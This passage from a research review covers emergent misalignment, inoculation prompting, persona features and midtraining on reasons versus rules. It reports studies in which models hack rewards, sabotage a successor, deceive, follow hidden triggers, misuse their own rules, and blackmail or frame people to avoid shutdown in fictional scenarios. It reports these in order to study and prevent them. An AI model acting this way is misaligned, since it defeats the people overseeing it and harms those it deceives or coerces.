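The controlled pair is the better evidence, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. In a separate evaluation with automatic graders on about 9,000 prompts, the controlled model was also safer when a request could serve either good or bad purposes. Its helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, but part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which scores a flat refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives at least 2.

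The automatic graders found slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit activity after safe-completion training, the kind of error the product might encourage. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, because unsafe replies were generally less severe under the new method. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

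A model trained on safe completions must still use examples to learn where a broad overview ends and practical instructions begin, and the graders have to draw that line correctly. But mistakes near this boundary are less serious, because a slightly overcautious model leaves out a detail instead of giving the user nothing, as a refusal-trained model would. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that likewise moves from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives.

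Models that carry out tasks also act unsafely less often when they have a safe alternative. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4 to 7.4% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user wanted, and in 26.8 to 40.0% when there wasn't. The gap also appeared in 408 closely matched pairs of cases, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on ten tasks, with and without a safe alternative. Unsafe actions fell from 18% to 8% when there was one. In those cases, the models took the alternative 55% of the time and declined or asked for guidance 37% of the time.

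## Does it matter whether the model takes itself to be breaking a rule?

The effects of harmful training can spread beyond its examples, as they did when o4-mini learned to sabotage its successor. How far they spread seems to depend on how the examples present the harmful act. One way to test this is to train two copies of a model on the same outputs, one with prompts that make the outputs a violation and the other with prompts that ask for them, and then test both copies on something unrelated.

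Betley and colleagues came close to this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests with replies. The replies contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and that went unmentioned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers to open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" 20% of the time, and the rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

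In a second version, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure replies and changed only the users' messages, which requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect.

The comparison doesn't quite isolate rule-breaking, though. None of the prompts stated a rule against insecure code, so the first version broke only an unstated one. Besides giving permission, the teacher's request means the assistant isn't deceiving anyone and is much less likely to cause harm, because a teacher who asks for a flaw knows it is there.

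### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a request in the training prompt makes this much difference, a developer can add one on purpose. This is called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Two groups developed the method at the same time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

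They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, one contained examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and one contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. Without it, the models still wrote insecure code, hacked rewards or professed odd tastes, so the instruction hadn't simply stopped them from learning.

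The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model often makes subtle coding errors worked about as well as the one about malice. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained smaller models on four kinds of flawed data. These taught the models to write code that passes only the visible test, to judge restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance, to agree with users' answers to maths problems, and to write toxic replies in online debates. Asking for the bad behaviour during training reduced it in all four settings, usually with little loss of the useful skill. Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse.

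Wichers and colleagues also tried correcting models with an instruction after ordinary training. For example, they told a model that had learned to agree with users that the user's solution might be wrong. The best of seven such warnings made the model only slightly less likely to endorse a wrong answer. Most instructions that presented the user as correct during training worked better. In these experiments, asking for the behaviour during training was generally more effective than warning against it afterwards.

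### Reward hacking in production training

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own models. The models learned to hack coding tasks, getting high scores without doing the work properly, and became misaligned outside those tasks too. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models hacking was acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting, reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. Its researchers suggest that models learn to associate hacking with misalignment during pretraining, and that permission to hack interrupts this association.

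Other remedies were less effective. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks. The researchers also edited the prompts after the model had produced the hacks, so that hacking appeared to have been allowed, and then fine-tuned on the edited records, but the misalignment still spread.

A prompt that forbids hacking can still be a useful source of good examples. In a method called recontextualisation, which Dubiński and colleagues also describe, researchers collect a model's replies to prompts that discourage bad behaviour, then train the model on those replies as if the prompts had allowed bad behaviour. The model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. Training with a prompt that forbids a hack and a scoring program that rewards it would instead give the model many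 examples of successful disobedience. If bad behaviour spreads because the model takes itself to be breaking a rule, this kind of training should be especially harmful.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is weaker. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, attempted a replication with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to hack, but became misaligned less consistently. In the comments on their post, a reader noted that the prompt asking the model to hack had produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. The respondent agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. The 75–90% figure comes from the most realistic setting, but it reflects only one company's training.

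### Stating what the model still represents as false

Reward hacks and insecure code are at least somewhat harmful, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from harm. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) removed most of the harm by training models on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, graded by how wrong they were. A mildly wrong trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics.

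Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then took 12 facts that the model already knew and generated training text for a false version of each in two ways. The "instructed" prompt told a model to answer according to the false version and never admit that it was false. The "immersive" prompt described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the resulting questions and answers, without the prompts. Both kinds of training taught the model to state the false version, but the immersive text caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

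To find out why, they used a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state how strongly it represents a statement as true. After training, they scored the true and false versions of each fact. The more the true version still outscored the false one, the more misaligned the model was. Excluding an outlying fact about Pluto, the correlation was 0.96 for the instructed text and 0.80 for the immersive text. Models trained on the instructed text more often stated something that their internal state still represented as false.

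The explicit instruction to say something false led to the worse result, but the researchers had removed that instruction before training. The model was therefore trained only on confident falsehoods, with nothing to explain them. Inoculation keeps the request in the training examples, so this result need not count against it.

The experiment doesn't prove that asserting something the model represents as false causes the misalignment. The two sets of answers also differ enough in wording that a program that only counts words can tell them apart. Even when the true version survived equally well, the immersive text caused less misalignment. A falsehood the model strongly resists may also require larger changes to its parameters, which could have more side effects.

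The training text looks harmless, which makes it hard for developers to screen out. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although it caught most of the openly harmful advice used for comparison.

### What sort of agent would do this?

The leading explanation is that a model treats the acts in its training examples as evidence about the character it is supposed to have. Pretraining text describes many kinds of people, and the model learns from it which acts tend to go together. For example, someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's code would probably also give untrustworthy medical advice.

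Bayes' rule shows why the request makes a difference. Suppose the assistant is either malicious (M) or helpful (H), and the act is writing insecure code. Then

P(M | act) = P(act | M) P(M) / [ P(act | M) P(M) + P(act | H) P(H) ]

Suppose there is initially a 1% chance that an assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant adds an unrequested flaw half the time, and a helpful one does so once in a thousand replies. After one flawed reply, the probability of malice is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%. But if a teacher has asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, say 90% of the time, and the probability of malice stays at 1%. Training may have a similar effect, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation and the numbers are invented.

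The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4o's internal states before and after training on bad advice. Several features became more active, including one that the researchers interpreted as a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models that had become misaligned.

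Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where o3-mini received rewards for wrong answers but no examples to copy. Some of the models mentioned personas such as a "bad boy" in their written reasoning. However, when the researchers rewarded hacking on real coding tasks, the models deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become broadly misaligned.

Similar features appear in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open models. They strengthened single features in models that had been behaving well and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

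The character explanation also accounts for some results that rule-breaking alone doesn't. Liking out-of-tune recorder solos breaks no rule, yet training on such tastes still caused some broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers malice from the examples. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" openly assigns the model a bad character for the length of the prompt, rather than permitting insecure code as a teacher's request does. The insecure code then fits the assigned character, so it is weak evidence of how the model should behave without the prompt. Permission seems to be only one of several ways to explain an act that would otherwise count as evidence of bad character.

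### Simpler explanations

The experiment with Spanish shows that inoculation can work without any notion of character. Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

The earlier arithmetic for penalties also works in reverse. A fine-tuning step that makes output k more likely raises its logit by η(1 − p_k). If insecure code has a probability of 0.02 under an ordinary prompt, the increase is 0.98η. If the instruction has raised the probability to 0.80, the increase is only 0.20η, about a fifth as large.

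This fits another result from Wichers and colleagues. The more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it generally protected the model during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. The exception was a fifth test, in which no instruction made the base version of Qwen 2 hack before training, but several still protected it well. Reduced surprise is therefore probably not the whole mechanism.

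Inoculation might also just tie the bad behaviour to the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by adding cues from the training examples to otherwise ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in some of their experiments and in a related one from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026).

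| Training | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a training cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Bad advice with an inoculation prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 48.1 |

The first row qualifies the original finding about the teacher's request. The request prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but not entirely on prompts that resembled the training data. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, showed only 0.3% misalignment with the cue. In the last row, the cue was the inoculation prompt itself, which is an instruction to be a malicious assistant, so some of the 48.1% may be the model simply following that instruction.

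Obedience can't explain the other triggers. After inoculation against insecure code, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model. Tan and colleagues got misaligned answers with "You write secure code".

A prohibition can also trigger the behaviour it forbids. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt, seven of the ten resulting models identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, though these varied widely between training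 runs for such prompts. The model had apparently learned to respond to something the two prompts share, despite the word "never".

Kwon and colleagues found that, across their test prompts, a prompt tended to bring back more misalignment the closer it put the model's internal state to its state on the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller of two Qwen models and 0.77 for the larger. Similarity of meaning, as measured by a separate language model, was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. These are correlations, so they don't show that the similar internal state causes the misalignment.

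These results are strong evidence that models tie behaviour to features of the prompt. This explains when the bad behaviour appears, but the character explanation still accounts for why it is broader than the behaviour in the training examples. When a model trained on insecure code sees the cue, it also gives harmful advice and expresses extreme views about subjects unrelated to code. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a way to combine the two explanations. If a model contains several ways of behaving, training may change which one it expresses without changing any of them. The demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show only that this can happen.

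*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This probably contributes in some cases, but two results count against it as the main cause. Wang and colleagues got similarly high misalignment by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. And if insecure code alone eroded safety training, it should also have done so in the teaching version, which had the same replies.

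### Where inoculation fails

An inoculation prompt works poorly if the model can't or won't follow it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data that combined capital letters with hate speech, wanting it to learn only the capitals. The model refused to follow an inoculation prompt requesting hate speech, and the prompt then failed to stop it from learning hate speech from the data. A strong existing prohibition can thus interfere with a method meant to preserve it. Inoculation also failed when the unwanted behaviour was a new skill, writing in a cipher the model couldn't yet use.

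The developer also has to know in advance what behaviour to ask for, and small changes in wording can matter. In the experiment on agreeing with users, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Their early results suggest that protection weakens as training goes on. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to comply with explicit requests for the bad behaviour. Riché and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, a prompt that invites hacking can lead the model to try more hacks.

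Hidden triggers may be less of a problem in Anthropic's training because the model learns from its own replies and reasons before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for answers written by another model. Training on written reasoning as well as answers reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although training on the same answers without the reasoning reduced it to 6.3%. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning itself.

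Researchers have also tried to confine the bad behaviour to a more unusual cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tied it to a password as well as an inoculation prompt. The correct password brought out the most misalignment, but some also appeared when the password was wrong or missing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the bad examples with an invented word. This let harmless features of the examples, such as being in German, carry over to other contexts while holding back the misalignment, but the method worked less well than ordinary inoculation.

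Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a set of extra parameters. They train them to produce the bad behaviour, attach them while the model learns its real task, and then discard them. The simplest version held back hate speech and the cipher where prompts had failed, and it left fewer and weaker triggers. But it preserved less of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep, and the results of their nine experiments are too uncertain to say how much better it is overall.

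## Do reasons and positive wording make prohibitions generalise better?

A developer can add a reason to a prohibition, as in "do not diagnose users, because nobody can examine a patient through a chat window", or a replacement, as in "when users describe symptoms, give general facts and suggest a doctor". The reason helps a model decide whether the rule covers a novelist's question about a fictional patient, but it doesn't settle whether the model should refer a dizzy user to a doctor or refuse to answer. The replacement settles that, but it doesn't help with the novelist's question.

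### Judgment or rules?

Askell and Carlsmith's argument for giving reasons is similar to the character explanation of emergent misalignment. They think that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of what it is. For example, they worry that if Claude learned to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even when this didn't serve the user, it might come to see itself as an entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and behave that way in other situations. They expect good judgment combined with a few well-understood rules to generalise better than unexplained constraints.

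Their example is a requirement, so positive wording alone doesn't avoid the problem. The rule doesn't explain why Claude should make an unhelpful referral, so the referral can look like self-protection. An unexplained ban on discussing emotions could teach the same lesson.

Askell and Carlsmith also acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. They therefore favour rules where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The constitution's hard constraints are rules of this kind, and it tries to explain them too.

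The opposing view is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that a longer list of explicit rules covers more cases. For example, an assistant that understands why it shouldn't diagnose people might still justify diagnosing a user who can't afford a doctor. A subrule saying that the ban applies to such users would rule this out. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) connects these two views with some of the differences between Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The documents differ in degree, since OpenAI's has many worked examples that call for judgment and Anthropic's has some hard constraints.

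### The same examples with different reasons

Li and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested the two views. Their method adds a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they train the model on varied synthetic documents that discuss its model specification. They then fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification intends.

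In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B first trained on different documents about an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents explained the preferences by the value of affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences. The first copy also came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

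The cheese conversations fit several values, just as the pupil's sums fit several rules, and the documents determined which value the models learned. If prohibitions work similarly, a model trained on documents about lawsuits might extend a ban on diagnosis to legal advice. However, the experiment taught preferences about cheese rather than prohibitions, and it didn't put the models under any pressure to ignore what they had learned.

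Li and colleagues' second experiment did include temptation. A model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools, very unlike the test. The table shows how often the models acted harmfully.

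| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining might have helped because it gave the models reasons for the rules, or because it gave them more detail about the rules. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was about as long as the second. All three conditions used the same amount of training text.

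Both longer specifications led to less harmful behaviour than the bare rules, so the advocates of detailed rules are partly right. Reasons did better than subrules against one particular failure, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. This is when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. A model with a rule about protecting the company's data might argue, for example, that the rule requires it to sabotage its replacement. The rates of policy misuse were:

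| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A plausible explanation is that each subrule blocks only one reinterpretation. A model that has learned a rule's purpose can recognise many reinterpretations that defeat that purpose, including ones the author never listed.

More fine-tuning can erase the advantage of midtraining. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the largest numbers, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining when it was fine-tuned on examples with written reasoning. Both versions showed almost no harmful behaviour, so the test was too easy to show which would do better on a harder one. With midtraining, Qwen3 reached a similar result using about a tenth as many of these examples. The result doesn't favour training without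 reasons, because the version that skipped midtraining still learned from written reasoning.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company responded when Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They measured how often a model took the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, using a different kind of scenario for each. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate across the three kinds of scenario after different kinds of further training.

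| Training examples | Amount | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The assistant resists and discusses the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The 15% is surprisingly high because the training scenarios closely resembled the test, and the assistant did the right thing in all of them. The researchers produced the better examples by adding an instruction to the prompt when generating replies, then removing it before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. With this instruction, the model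 discussed its ethics and values in its replies, whereas in the plain replies, generated without it, the model often just ignored the temptation. Training on the better replies left about a fifth as much harmful behaviour as training on the plain ones.

In the last row, the user faces the temptation instead of the assistant. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of temptation scenarios, and took about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the three tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed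 anyone but still misbehaved in very different situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The improvement may not come from reasons alone. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, harmful behaviour rose to 19%. That step could have changed the advice's recommendations as well as its explanations. Similarly, in an excerpt from one of the better replies to the temptation scenarios, the assistant plans to document the problem, state its objection and use proper channels. This shows the model what to do instead of cheating, as well as why it shouldn't cheat.

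The company also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories could describe a character's motives as well as its actions, and most were unrelated to blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that discourage harm.

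Anthropic wrote the constitution, trained the models and chose the tests, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its training works. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They warn that other developers may get different results, and they don't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking when training rewards it.

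### Reasons that later training overrides

An independent test gave less encouraging results. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to jobs. The clerk could pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which determines who is eligible and whose turn it is without mentioning cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew due under the charter was also the cheapest.

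When the charter later favoured a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. A model trained on documents about profit was less fragile. Its rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

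The model that had stopped following the charter still answered questions about its clauses correctly, and still expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. A developer who only asked it about its rules would not have noticed the change. This matters for real prohibitions because large training sets contain mistakes, and a small number of replies in which the assistant diagnoses someone could undo the effect of a thorough explanation of why it shouldn't.

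Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct decisions involving only five of the charter's seven clauses, to test how well they would follow the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter, and 19% if it had trained on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the improvement came from the examples rather than the explanation.

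The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of later training. In a Gemma 4 model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

The charter is in one respect a weak test of whether reasons help. The prompts for generating the documents made applying the charter exactly the clerk's "defining objective", so a clerk follows a clause mainly because it is in the charter, which is a much thinner reason than those in Anthropic's constitution. Baines and colleagues also trained most versions only once, and they acknowledge that frontier developers may have better methods.

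Two other studies found that the effects of such documents can fade. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report that the advantage of teaching values through documents disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well in fictional scenarios, and a second copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations or on tasks with tools.

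OpenAI's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI didn't test documents that explain a model specification and deliberately left out safety training. In Anthropic's experiment, the later training reinforced what the documents taught. In OpenAI's, the later training was mostly unrelated to the documents, and in the least successful version of the charter experiment, a small part of it worked against them. The effect of giving reasons may last only if later training is consistent with them, but these studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that.

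### Do models follow the wording people prefer?

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the wording of principles for constitutional AI. In this method, a model uses a written principle to choose between two replies, and developers train a model on the choices. They collected 185 principles and labelled each one positive, such as "Choose the response that is the most helpful", or negative, such as "Choose the response that is least aggressive". They then had Llama-3-8B apply every principle to 1,800 conversations and checked how often it chose the reply that people had preferred.

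The odds of matching people's choices were 1.27 times as high for positive principles as for negative ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe positive principles as 27% more likely to match, which overstates the difference because 1.27 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a negative principle matched 55% of the time, its odds would be 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, or a probability of 61%. The difference is real but small, and the average across all principles was only 57.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

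The researchers then fine-tuned a model using 58 principles from an early Anthropic constitution. For each principle, another copy of Llama-3-8B judged whether the fine-tuned model's replies or the original model's followed it better. This time negative principles did better, making up eight of the ten principles on which the fine-tuned model did best and only two of the ten on which it did worst. The fine-tuned model beat the original 62% of the time on caution about medical advice but only 26% of the time on friendliness.

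So the framing that better matched people's preferences was not the one the trained model followed best. But neither comparison isolates the effect of wording, because the positive and negative principles also differed in topic. Many negative principles concerned specific behaviour, while many positive ones concerned broad ideals such as human rights. The results for the principle about medical caution show how much the topic matters. It was among the worst at matching people's preferences, at 51.3%, probably because people often like replies that give advice. But it was among the principles the model followed best after fine-tuning, which used conversations from a dataset about avoiding harm. Such training would probably make a model more cautious and less friendly whatever the principles' wording.

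The method also can't measure the main weakness of prohibitions. When there are only two replies to choose from, rejecting one selects the other, so "least unreliable" and "most reliable" pick the same reply.

### Teaching a robot what "except the chips" allows

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have a severe version of the problem, and may hand over a knife when asked for any tool except the knife. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers mostly train these models on positive instructions, such as "place the fries on the plate". One of them, π0.5, carried out 92.8% of positive instructions in simulation but only 2.6% of instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate".

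Like "serve something other than the chips", these instructions include a task, so a robot that does nothing also fails.

The researchers' method, NegaAlign, links each negated instruction to the positive ones that satisfy it. If the negated instruction rules out the chips, the permitted instructions might be those for the hamburger and the fries, and the instruction for the chips is the excluded one. A frozen copy of the model processes a permitted instruction and the excluded one for the same scene, and the differences between its two responses show which parts of the image matter to the choice. The researchers then train a few small added layers until the model's internal response to the negated instruction resembles its response to the permitted one. A gate in these layers detects whether an instruction is negated, so that positive instructions pass through almost unchanged.

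The researchers compared this with two other remedies. One was to record demonstrations of robots obeying negated instructions and train on those too. The other was to have a separate model look at the scene and rewrite the instruction as a positive command. The results for π0.5 were:

| Method | Positive instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positive instructions only | 92.8% | 2.6% |
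| Rewriting as a positive command | 71.6% | 55.7% |
| NegaAlign | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Training on negated demonstrations too | 91.4% | 88.6% |

NegaAlign worked as well as the extra demonstrations but required none, and its added training took 4.6 hours instead of 180. It helped two other robot models less, raising their success with negated instructions from 1.1% to 57.8% and from 15.4% to 63.3%. On a physical robot arm controlled by π0.5, it raised success from 12.4% to 88.8% over 250 trials.

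The poor result for rewriting is more likely due to the rewriter than to positive wording, because the robot was very good at following positive commands. The rewriter was a small model with 2 billion parameters that had to work out from an image which action was permitted. Rewriting succeeded 94% of the time when the instruction excluded an object by an attribute, about the same as NegaAlign, but only 25.5% of the time when the instruction involved a comparison between objects. Turning a prohibition into a requirement means choosing what the robot should do instead, and if that choice is wrong, a robot that follows the requirement perfectly will still do the wrong thing.

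NegaAlign adapts a robot to a chosen set of negated instructions, so its scores don't show that the robot would obey a new kind of prohibition. It also requires someone to list actions that satisfy each instruction, which is easy for a tray of food. If a chat assistant is told not to diagnose, a developer can list only a few of the acceptable replies, and the model has to generalise from those.

### Replacing a ban with a plan

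Giving a language model a structure to follow can also work better than a prohibition. Peng and colleagues found that telling a model not to reveal an answer made its written reasoning depend more on that answer. They also tried having the model outline its reasoning first, with the answer visible throughout. The outline labels each step, for example as planning, retrieval, inference or evaluation, and briefly describes its purpose. The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline.

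The table compares the two approaches with a plain request for reasoning. Lower scores are better in the first two columns. The last two show how well Qwen3-8B did on two tests after training on reasoning produced in each way. ArenaHard consists of difficult open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests longer conversations.

| Instruction | Words shared with the answer | Dependence on the answer while writing | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge |
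|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 38.2 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 56.3 | 39.4 |

Peng and colleagues argue that the outline gives the model something to aim for, so it doesn't have to keep checking its words against the forbidden answer. That explanation is speculative. The practical benefit appeared in all four models they trained, but not on every task. On a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 70% before any of this training, 35% after training with the ban and 40% after training with the outline.

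The outline does much more than restate the ban positively. It adds a stage of writing, which might improve the reasoning by itself. It also includes a prohibition, because the descriptions mustn't reveal particular values. A step may be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The positive structure therefore seems to have made a ban easier to obey without removing the need for one.

### What positive wording can cost

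People who write prompts are often told to say what the model should do instead of what it shouldn't. The experiments with robots and outlines support a modest version of this advice, which is to give the model a good way to comply. They don't support deleting the prohibition. In the Taboo experiment, models broke the rules far more often when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words.

Replacing a prohibition with a requirement changes what is allowed. A ban on F permits every available option outside F, or A − F. A requirement permits only R, the set of options that satisfy it. The replacement therefore forbids everything in A − F that is not in R and permits anything in both R and F.

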